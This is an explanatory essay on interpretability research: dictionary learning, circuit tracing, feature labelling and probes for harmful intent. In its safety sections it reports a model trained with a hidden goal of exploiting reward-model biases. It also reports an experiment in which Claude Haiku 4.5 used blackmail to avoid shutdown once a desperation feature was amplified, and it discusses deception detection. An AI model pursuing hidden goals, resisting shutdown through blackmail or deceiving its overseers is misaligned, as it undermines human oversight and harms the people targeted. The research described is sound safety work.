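Comparing two transformers gives some evidence that the features aren't just products of the method. The group trained a second model from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it too. They then matched each feature in the first dictionary to the feature in the second whose activity on the same texts correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when neurons were matched the same way. But the two models had the same architecture and training data, so this is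 a fairly weak replication. The comparison also doesn't show that splitting ever stops. From one dictionary size to the next, some features merged as well as split, so a small dictionary is not simply a coarser version of a large one.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues settled an open question by showing that dictionary learning works on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. That model, released in March 2024, is old now, but the results are still a large part of the case that a large enough dictionary suffices. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. Other features responded both to security holes in program code and to abstract discussions of security holes. The training loss fell roughly as a power law in the computing power used, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than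 the best number of training steps. So within the range they tested, larger dictionaries continued to help.

The number of features that ever fired grew more slowly than the dictionary. About 2% of features never fired in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. A 32-fold increase in size therefore gave about 11 times as many live features, though better training might recover some of the others.

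Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger a dictionary must be before the concept gets its own feature. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought it likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of the full set of features, and that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model did. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't show that the full set doesn't exist.

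### Why a fixed list might be enough

A million features have more than enough combinations for every text that anyone will write. Bricken and colleagues add that the space of possible activations grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and they see no way to search or understand it unless it splits into parts that people can understand one at a time. If 100 features can each be on or off, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, states, but 100 descriptions cover them all, provided each feature means the same thing whatever the other features are doing.

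Another argument starts from the weights. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fits in a 16-gigabyte file. Together with the code that runs the model, that file determines what the model does with every text, including texts nobody has written yet. So a finite description that covers all inputs exists, and whatever the model does with an invented name must come from a finite set of mechanisms. This shows that open-ended inputs don't require an infinite list. It doesn't show that the finite description can take the form of features with meanings, or that it would be short enough for anyone to use.

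A short list of features can also account for text of any length. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads or writes symbols. Bricken and colleagues found groups of features that behave like small automata. One feature makes a token more likely, the model writes that token, and the token activates another feature at the next step. The base64 feature can do this alone, since it responds to base64 and makes more base64 likely. Two other features together produce variable names such as "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE". One responds to all-caps words and makes an underscore more likely. The other responds to underscores and makes another all-caps word more likely.

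These two entries explain the shape of such names at any length, but not which words are in them. The features affect each other only through the text the model writes. Bricken and colleagues point out that the model learned each feature because of patterns in the training text, not so that the features would work together. Their model also had only one layer. In a deep model, much of the computation on a single token happens between layers, so a catalogue also needs the connections between features in different layers.

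### Circuit tracing

The best-developed attempt to find those connections is circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They replace a model's MLP layers with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, leave the attention layers unchanged, and call the result a replacement model.

One way to test the replacement model is to run it and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. For a small research model with 18 layers and a transcoder with 10 million features, the predictions matched on about 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder had 30 million features but reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalized error of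 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

Small errors add up in these runs, because each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it. To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version of the replacement model for each prompt, and draw the graph from that:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalization factors, then hold both at those values.
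2. At each layer and position, they compare the transcoder's output with that of the original MLP layer and add the difference back in. These differences are the error nodes. An error node can affect later features, but it has no inputs and no interpretation, so nobody can trace a path back beyond it.
3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. An edge between two features is again the earlier one's strength times a fixed factor, which here includes the recorded attention weights and so holds only for that prompt. Apart from a constant, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold.
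4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, down to the nodes and edges that most affect the output.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that do the same job on this prompt into "supernodes".
6. They go back to the original model, strengthen or suppress some of the features, and check whether the effects are the ones that the graph predicts.

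The second step makes the corrected version match the original however good or bad the dictionary is, so evidence that the features are right has to come from the size of the error nodes and the tests in the last step.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued it with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

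In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". This group and the Texas features both activate a "say Austin" group, which promotes the answer. The Texas, "say a capital" and Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, so the two-step route exists alongside something more like a memorized association.

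This graph is also a convenient example of how pruning works. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of one node on another along paths of every length is the matching entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose, with invented numbers and a simplified graph, that the rescaled edges are these:

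| Edges into | from "Dallas" | from "capital" | from Texas | from "say Austin" | from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "say Austin" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output "Austin" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

"Dallas" influences the output by 0.1 directly, by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 through Texas, and by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27 through Texas and "say Austin", for a total of 0.55. "Capital" contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the errors contribute the remaining 0.21. Errors therefore account for more than a fifth of the answer, although they supply only a tenth of the input to each node. For a real prompt in the 18-layer model, the share of influence that traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors was 0.61, compared with 0.37 when each layer had a separate transcoder.

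By default, the group keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a stricter one left 27, but the stricter graph accounted for less of the input to the important nodes.

Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features in the Dallas graph before testing it by changing those features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

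They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a graph of the same shape, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is probably the best evidence in the example for a reusable catalogue. The California features came from another prompt and still worked when the group put them into this one, so the step from a state to its capital can't be specific to Dallas and Texas. Similar swaps worked with other places. When the place wasn't a US state, the group sometimes had to make the new features stronger, perhaps because they fit this circuit less well.

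The tests are still much coarser than the graph's predictions. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, push them below zero instead of just switching them off, and pick the range of layers where the effect is largest. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graph's predicted influence and the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The broad outline of the Dallas graph seems well supported, but the exact sizes of its edges seem much less so.

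*ADAG* (2026), which describes attribution graphs automatically, returns to this example. It sorts the features for the question into clusters and lists output probabilities for each. For 12 of 14 clusters, "Austin" has a probability above 99%. The probability falls to 1.0% for a cluster about Sacramento and other capitals that begin with S, and to 2.6% for one about Austin, Dallas and capitals. These figures appear to come from changing one cluster at a time. If so, most such changes leave the answer unchanged. Some of the other clusters are about Albany, Tallahassee and Atlanta, so the full graph contains much more than the path from Dallas to Austin.

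### New inputs from old entries

The model must have seen the facts behind the Dallas prompt many times. Ameisen and colleagues also gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The organization is invented, so the model can't have memorized its acronym.

The graph had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The features for each word activated features for saying its first letter in the right place, and these led to a "say DAG" group. When the researchers suppressed the features for one word, the features for its initial weakened. A "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". On the catalogue view, a finite list should handle a new name in this way, by combining features already on the list.

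But "DAG" is also a common abbreviation in computer science, and the last step used features specific to that string. An acronym without its own features would have been a harder test. The graph also shows little about the role of "National". The researchers suspect this word matters mainly by influencing where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small part of the mechanism. So the method can explain some computations in terms of dictionary features, but we can learn little from the published examples about how many.

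Reading the graphs is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of this work, people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At one minute per feature, labelling a dictionary of 30 million features by hand would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person. A usable catalogue therefore needs automatic labels, although Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable.

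*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives examples of labelled features for the Dallas question. They include features for Texas, for Dallas and for saying the name of a capital city. They also include a feature for "capital" in the financial sense, and one that responds to state names and makes the word "governor" more likely. The last two labels may well be accurate, but neither feature has an obvious part in answering the question. A label doesn't show whether a feature matters here, so one has to look at the feature's connections.

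### Safety by listing the features

Much of the interest in a complete catalogue comes from AI safety. Testing a model on examples can show that it behaved well on those examples, but not that it will never deceive anyone. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested that a full list of features might help establish claims about what a model will never do. If researchers could go through every unit of the computation, they might be able to rule out certain circuits. Even an incomplete list could help with monitoring, since researchers could watch for particular features activating while the model runs.

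Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and dangerous weapons. They warned against reading much into this, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. A model without a deception feature would have trouble processing a detective novel. So the check has to establish when each feature is active and what it does, not just whether the list contains bad names.

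An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows how such a check might succeed. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text had described these biases in a fictional study. In a dictionary of 10 million features, the group found one for the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they removed the conversation format from the same text. When they suppressed the features related to the biases, the probability that the model would begin an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

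Anyone who reviewed the list and noticed a feature for reward-model biases in every conversation would have had good reason to look further. But the researchers knew what goal they were looking for, an advantage real auditors might not have.

The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to one of the biases, which was to put chocolate in recipes. When someone asked the model for the best ingredient for a soup, it answered "Chocolate", mostly because ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, also made "chocolate" more likely in this model. Suppressing the bias features did change the answer to "vegetables", so the list would still have helped. But nobody who read the label "herbs" would have suspected a problem. Much of the problem was in a connection between features that looked harmless, and 30 million features have about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ possible pairs.

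### Where the proponents stand

By 2025, the researchers who had built the largest dictionaries no longer expected size alone to be enough. They still thought size mattered, and Ameisen and colleagues attribute some of their reconstruction errors to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. But they also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the larger the dictionary, the fewer prompts each feature tended to cover.

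If the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues is right, we should expect this, since a larger dictionary comes closer to a very fine-grained ideal set. But the larger dictionary makes it harder to find what the twelve prompts have in common. Ameisen and colleagues get around this by grouping features by hand, which takes a lot of work and makes it difficult to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. They think the remedy is probably a hierarchical dictionary, with general and specific features side by side, rather than a longer flat list.

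They still aim for a description of the whole model, which they call the "North Star" of circuit research and describe as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". They write that their own work falls short of this because an attribution graph is valid only for the prompt it was built for. They leave open whether gradual improvements to transcoders and to methods for attention will be enough, or whether a quite different way of decomposing the network will work better.

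## The view that a feature's meaning depends on its role

The herb features that led a model to recommend chocolate for soup had accurate labels that did not reveal the problem. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that a feature has no meaning apart from what the rest of the network does with it. On this view, a list of labelled features leaves out most of the explanation, however long the list is.

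Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on sparse autoencoders, argued for this view in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He suspected that many research plans relied on the strong feature hypothesis, though few people would defend it if it were spelled out. Some of his arguments count against any fixed list of directions, while others count only against the usual way of labelling features, by reading the texts on which each is most active.

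### Directions and labels

Smith starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent the variables they compute with as directions in activation space. The weak version applies this to some of these variables, perhaps many, and the strong version to all or nearly all of them. A catalogue meant to explain everything a model computes needs the strong version, but the evidence consists of examples. However many directions with clear meanings researchers find, other variables may not be represented as directions. Smith calls the weak version well supported. When some readers doubted even that, he replied that networks uncontroversially represent some things as directions, and conceded that his wording had arguably gone further than this.

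Monosemanticity is the separate assumption that each direction stands for one thing, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. Either assumption could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions, many of which match no human concept. Or it might store something easy to understand in another form, such as the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. Smith cites a paper that he thinks shows that one-dimensional features don't fully account for language models.

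Every dictionary of single directions is incomplete if the strong hypothesis is false, and better labels won't help. If only monosemanticity is false, a dictionary could still be complete, and the problem is with the labels people give its entries.

### What the top texts leave out

A program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions. The count affects what the program does, but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. Someone who saw only the input and the value of the count would struggle to work out what the count was for. Smith thinks networks may well have directions like this, which make sense only to someone who knows the procedure they belong to. His example is hypothetical, but he sees no reason why a transformer couldn't have such variables.

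A dictionary could include the counter. An SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction regardless of what the activations mean, so a direction that often contributes to them has a good chance of getting an entry. Researchers would then give the entry a misleading label or dismiss it as noise.

Smith also reports that when he used SAEs to study how Pythia models, a family of small language models, handle relative clauses, several features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the texts on which those features were most active across the whole dataset, many of the features seemed to be about something narrower. Suppose, for example, that one feature's top texts are all about sports teams. "Sports teams" would be a fair label for those texts, but in "The dogs that chased the cat", later layers may use the same feature only to choose "are" over "is".

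Top texts can mislead even when they have something obvious in common. Suppose that a model has to predict whether a traveller will call the weather "pleasant" or "unpleasant", and that the temperature $t$ runs from 0 (freezing) to 2 (scorching), with 1 the most pleasant. A feature that acts directly on the output adds a fixed amount to each logit per unit of strength. As it gets stronger, it can only push the odds of "pleasant" one way, so no single feature can make them rise and then fall. Two features can:

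$$\log \frac{P(\text{pleasant})}{P(\text{unpleasant})} = -1.5 + 3\,t - 6\,\max(0,\, t-1)$$

The first feature has strength $t$ and the second has strength $\max(0, t-1)$. The probability of "pleasant" is 18% at $t = 0$, 82% at $t = 1$ and 18% again at $t = 2$. The first feature is most active on scorching days, so someone labeling it from its top texts would call it something like "extreme heat", yet it always makes "pleasant" more likely. They would need to know about the second feature to make sense of this.

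These cases count against labels based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but none shows that a dictionary lacks an entry it needs. Smith's broader claim would count against any fixed label. He borrows Wittgenstein's idea that a word means what people use it for, and argues that a feature means whatever the network uses it for, which may differ between circuits. Even then, the label would have to change with the text, but the feature's direction and its connections through the weights would stay the same.

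### The regress

Smith objects that pointing to a feature for Arabic describes how a model stores the result of recognizing Arabic, but doesn't explain how it reached that result. The feature might only detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith turns this into a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asks, "how does the concept feature understand the concept?" A second feature that understands the first would raise the same question.

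This is a good objection to treating a label as an explanation, but it has less force against a dictionary that includes the connections between its features. In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activate the Texas feature, which makes "Austin" more likely, and nothing has to understand the Texas feature for this to happen. One can trace these steps back to the tokens and forward to the output, where the regress stops. But the labels then matter much less, because the graph would predict the same effects if the feature were labelled with a number instead of "Texas". Smith accepts that the hypothesis is easier to defend if it claims only that directions are the network's internal format, not that they mean anything to people, but he is sceptical of that version too.

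### Knowledge without an entry

Another of Smith's arguments comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A system represents knowledge explicitly if some part of it stands for that knowledge, as a line in a rulebook does, and tacitly if it behaves as the knowledge requires without having such a part.

Some knowledge has to be tacit. A chess player might look up the rule for how knights move, but applying it also takes know-how. If that know-how were another rule, the player would have to apply that one as well. Eventually some machinery has to produce legal moves without applying a further rule.

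The induction head from earlier is a small example of tacit knowledge in a transformer. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. A dictionary for the activations it reads would have entries for words and for tags that record the previous word. It would have no entry for the rule, because the rule is in the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ and never appears as an activation. Tacit knowledge is therefore a problem for every list of features, however large or well labeled, though a description that also includes the fixed connections can capture at least some of it.

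Smith's main example, the chess program AlphaZero, is harder to deal with. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible continuations. In a much simplified search, the program chooses between moves A and B. If it plays A, the opponent can choose between positions worth 0.6 and 0.5 to the program. If it plays B, the opponent can choose between positions worth 0.9 and 0.1. The opponent will pick whichever is worse for the program, so A is worth 0.5, B is worth 0.1, and the program plays A.

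The program records its choice, but the reason A is better lies in the whole comparison, and a real search compares a huge number of positions. Someone with a complete list of the network's features could tell how it evaluates each position, but would find no entry for why the program chose A. Smith grants that for some positions the network's own estimate is enough to identify the better option, in which case the knowledge is explicit. He also doesn't expect language models to contain a search of this kind. The example shows that a capable system can have knowledge that no entry records, but it doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is like that.

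Smith thinks goals may be tacit too. Bacteria are good at spreading their genes, although no part of a bacterium represents that goal. Someone who searched a model for a goal feature might find nothing, even though the model reliably pursued the goal.

### Replies and second thoughts

One reader of the essay pointed out that existing methods can't show whether some of a network's variables aren't directions, or whether they all are but many make no sense to people. Smith agreed that a clean test would be hard to design. He added that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict that a large enough, well-trained dictionary should settle on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

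The same reader and some collaborators had tested many concepts by adding a direction for each one and checking whether a model's behaviour changed accordingly. Many didn't work well, which the reader took as weak evidence that those concepts have no direction. The inference is shaky, since the researchers might have picked the wrong directions.

A commenter defended directions by arguing that a network that has to make a decision needs a boundary between the activations that lead to one outcome and those that lead to the other. If the boundary is flat, exactly one direction is perpendicular to it, and that direction is the variable that matters for the decision. Smith thought the question was empirical. He thought the best reason to believe in directions was that researchers had found many that held up well in tests, such as one that affects whether a chat model refuses a request.

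Someone also asked whether MLP layers are an obvious counterexample, since they are nonlinear by design. Smith called this the most straightforward reading, and explained that the superposition account treats whatever doesn't fit its directions as something like noise. But MLP layers are not a decisive counterexample, because the hypothesis concerns how a network stores its variables. A network can store them as directions and still compute one from another by nonlinear steps, as transcoders do. With enough freedom in those steps, though, the hypothesis could no longer rule much out.

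In his review, Smith writes that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. He also thinks researchers should study what a mechanism does in order to understand its representations, rather than the other way round. The review reports no new experiment, so his greater confidence seems to rest on the argument itself and on the field's move away from the view he attacked.

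### Reading a feature's role from its connections

If a feature's meaning depends on what the network does with it, the feature's connections should predict its effects better than the texts that activate it most strongly do. Anthropic reported a preliminary test of this in May 2026. On a prompt that asks for the colour of grass, several cross-layer transcoder features that respond to "green" are active. Two of them, A and B, are activated most strongly by similar texts and directly promote similar output words. Inhibiting B changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting A had no effect.

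The features that A and B feed into explain the difference. To find them, the researchers ranked each feature's fixed connections, weighted by how often the two connected features are active together. Without this weighting, the ranking would include features that rarely or never occur together. A feeds into features for the codes that web pages use for colours, while B feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". This suggested that A should matter on a prompt asking for a colour's code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

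They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to have changed the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score |
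|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top texts were hardly better than guessing here. But the researchers had chosen features that look alike, so this result is little evidence of how often top texts mislead in general. Downstream connections helped, though the score of 0.355 is still far from 0, and ten groups is a small sample.

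The researchers also found several features related to desperation and strengthened each one separately in Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. It resorted to blackmail only when they strengthened the one feature whose downstream connections suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it.

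*ADAG*, the system for describing attribution graphs automatically, measures a unit's role on each prompt. It works with MLP neurons instead of dictionary features, but the problem is the same. The paper argues that the usual descriptions suffer from "locality bias": they look at the text right around the place where a unit is active and at the words it promotes directly, although its causes may lie much earlier in the text and its effects much later. *ADAG* instead gives each neuron an attribution profile made of two lists. If $m$ is the neuron's activation, $e_i$ the embedding of input token $i$, and $\ell_j$ the logit of a possible output token $j$, the entries are

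$$\text{input}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\, \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial m}$$

The first list estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each candidate next token. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.3 per unit of activation, its entry for "Austin" in the second list is 0.6.

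To check for locality, the researchers sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position more than half the time. So a few words of context around a neuron's top activations leave out much of what most neurons respond to.

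The paper also uses these profiles to study a prompt about leftover pills that gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice in 28% of its replies. One group of 13 neurons is active on the word "pills". That activity alone would suggest the label "pills", but *ADAG* used the neurons' effects to label the group "pills safety redirect". Switching these neurons off raised the share of harmful replies to 88%, although it also made more of the replies incoherent. Another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", had the opposite effect to what its label suggests. Switching it off reduced harmful replies to zero, and doubling its activity raised them to 38%. A description of a unit's role therefore needs to be tested by changing the unit and observing the result.

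Labels that come mostly from top texts can also work well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes a method that gives a language model five top texts per feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, then groups the features by the resulting descriptions. The method doesn't use information about how the features influence each other, but it still found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew was there. Top texts seem to be good enough when a variable matches a familiar concept such as a state, but they are less good when it is a step in a procedure, as one would expect from the loop counter.

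A drawback of describing features by their roles is that the descriptions depend on the text used to produce them. An attribution profile is specific to the prompts that went into it, so it can't serve as a permanent entry in a catalogue. The downstream connections in Anthropic's test cover many texts, but they still depend on which features tend to occur together in the sample.

### Dictionaries and supervised probes

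Some researchers who hold this view conclude that a dictionary is a partial and approximate tool, useful for exploring a model, and that one should judge it by whether it helps with a task. The obvious competitor is a linear probe, a single direction that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property. If $x$ is an activation and $f_i(x)$ the strength of feature $i$, the two kinds of probe estimate the probability of the property as

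$$p_{\text{linear}} = \sigma(w \cdot x + c), \qquad p_{\text{SAE}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} v_i f_i(x) + c\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $S$ is a set of only $k$ features. A linear probe can use any direction at all, so one would expect it to win on data like its training data. On unfamiliar data, one might expect the SAE probe to do better, because a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

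In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They used 4,046 training examples. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training, and made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmful-looking requests harmless.

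The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar examples, with a score of 0.999, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

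The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Compared with probes trained on the original activations, these scored 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. So the dictionary was discarding information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

The SAE probes may have failed because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or because it is one but the dictionary lacked some of those concepts or had learned them badly. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture. Either way, the result is not an argument against directions as such. The linear probe is itself a direction, and it worked, so the information was there in linear form even though the dictionary had no feature that captured it well.

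Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on a wide range of datasets, under conditions they thought would favour SAEs: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets. Because some wins will always turn up among many datasets, the group tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods improved the combined result. They found no way of combining them that did so consistently. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but their advantage vanished once the group found a strong enough baseline.

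These comparisons test whether dictionaries help with classification, and a dictionary could explain a mechanism well without being the best classifier. But the results make it harder to argue that the dictionaries contain the concepts people most want to find.

Dictionaries have also helped researchers find flaws in their datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They removed this and similar flaws before making their comparison, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent result. They think they might never have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

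Kantamneni and colleagues also list earlier successes. One group used SAE features to remove a bias from a classifier, and another used them to find undesirable features in a model that had learned human preferences. In a third study, switching off SAE features was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when there was little labelled data. Each study looked at a single example, and some compared the SAE with alternatives more carefully than others.

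Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results, but kept SAEs as one tool among others. In December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure progress on test tasks.

### Why a missing feature proves little

In most of the successes, someone found a feature and then confirmed what it did, which an incomplete dictionary allows. If researchers find a feature for reward-model biases and suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, that result doesn't depend on which other features the dictionary lacks. But a missing entry shows that the model doesn't represent something only if the dictionary would otherwise have included it. Smith therefore thinks that dictionaries can be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour but can't guarantee that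 there is none, as safety by enumeration would require.

A feature's absence from a dictionary is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the dictionary finds more of the real features. Nobody knows how many of a language model's features a dictionary finds, because nobody has the true list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data with known features. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7–9% of the features, although the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance.

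Suppose that one thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a certain feature, that a dictionary finds each real feature with probability $q$, and that it never produces a false one. If the dictionary has no entry for the feature, the probability that the model has it anyway is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-q)}{0.5\,(1-q) + 0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

With $q = 0.09$, the probability after a failed search is 48%, only two percentage points lower than before. The dictionary would have to find about 95% of real features for a failed search to lower the probability to 5%. The true rate for language models could be much higher than in the artificial data, particularly for common concepts. It is probably lower for rare ones, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

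A supervised probe can look for one particular property, so it does not need a complete list of features. But it needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for a property like deception because it is difficult to establish what a model believes or intends. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, by Smith and a co-author, argues that an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single variable in the network. One reply was that belief in a particular fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, probably does correspond to something simple in the network, so a detector could look for cases where a model believes one thing and says another.

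If the reply is right, better dictionaries and probes should eventually let us detect many lies. But even a dictionary with every feature the model has would have no entry for intentions that are tacit in Dennett's sense. If some intentions are tacit in this way, the calculation above is too optimistic even at $q = 1$.

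## The view that the units of explanation are in the weights

The rule that an induction head follows is in its weight matrices, not in any activation. Some researchers conclude that the weights are a better place than the activations to look for units of explanation. They also argue that a dictionary learned only from activations, even one with no missing entries, can't show which patterns the network uses.

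### Patterns that the network does not use

In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguished features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give a short description of the vectors at one layer. Features of the model are the variables that the model uses in its computations, and they make a graph of the whole computation as simple as possible. They argued that methods that study one layer in isolation, such as SAEs, tend to find features of the activations.

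Suppose, in an example close to one of theirs, that every input is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, that $y$ always equals $x^2$ in the data, and that the network computes $x + y$. Activations that copy the inputs lie on a parabola. The network would add the two numbers in the same way if they were unrelated, but someone studying the activations would notice the parabola and might think it important. Text has far more structure than this, and a finite network can't use all of it.

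A variable that the network does use may also fail to stand out in the activations. Suppose an MLP layer approximates $x^2$ with a weighted sum of ten ReLU neurons, and later layers use only that sum. Then only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations matters, and the activations alone don't show which. The researchers expected an SAE to find several directions, probably none of them the right one, but they said only that the experiment would be easy, not that they had run it. For a single function, one can read the direction off the output weights. Finding the direction is much harder if a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons that it shares with others.

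### Colour and shape

Their most useful example has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's own variables are blue, red, square and circle. To see what an SAE would learn, suppose that each object's activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and that all four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Either of two four-entry dictionaries can then rebuild every activation perfectly.

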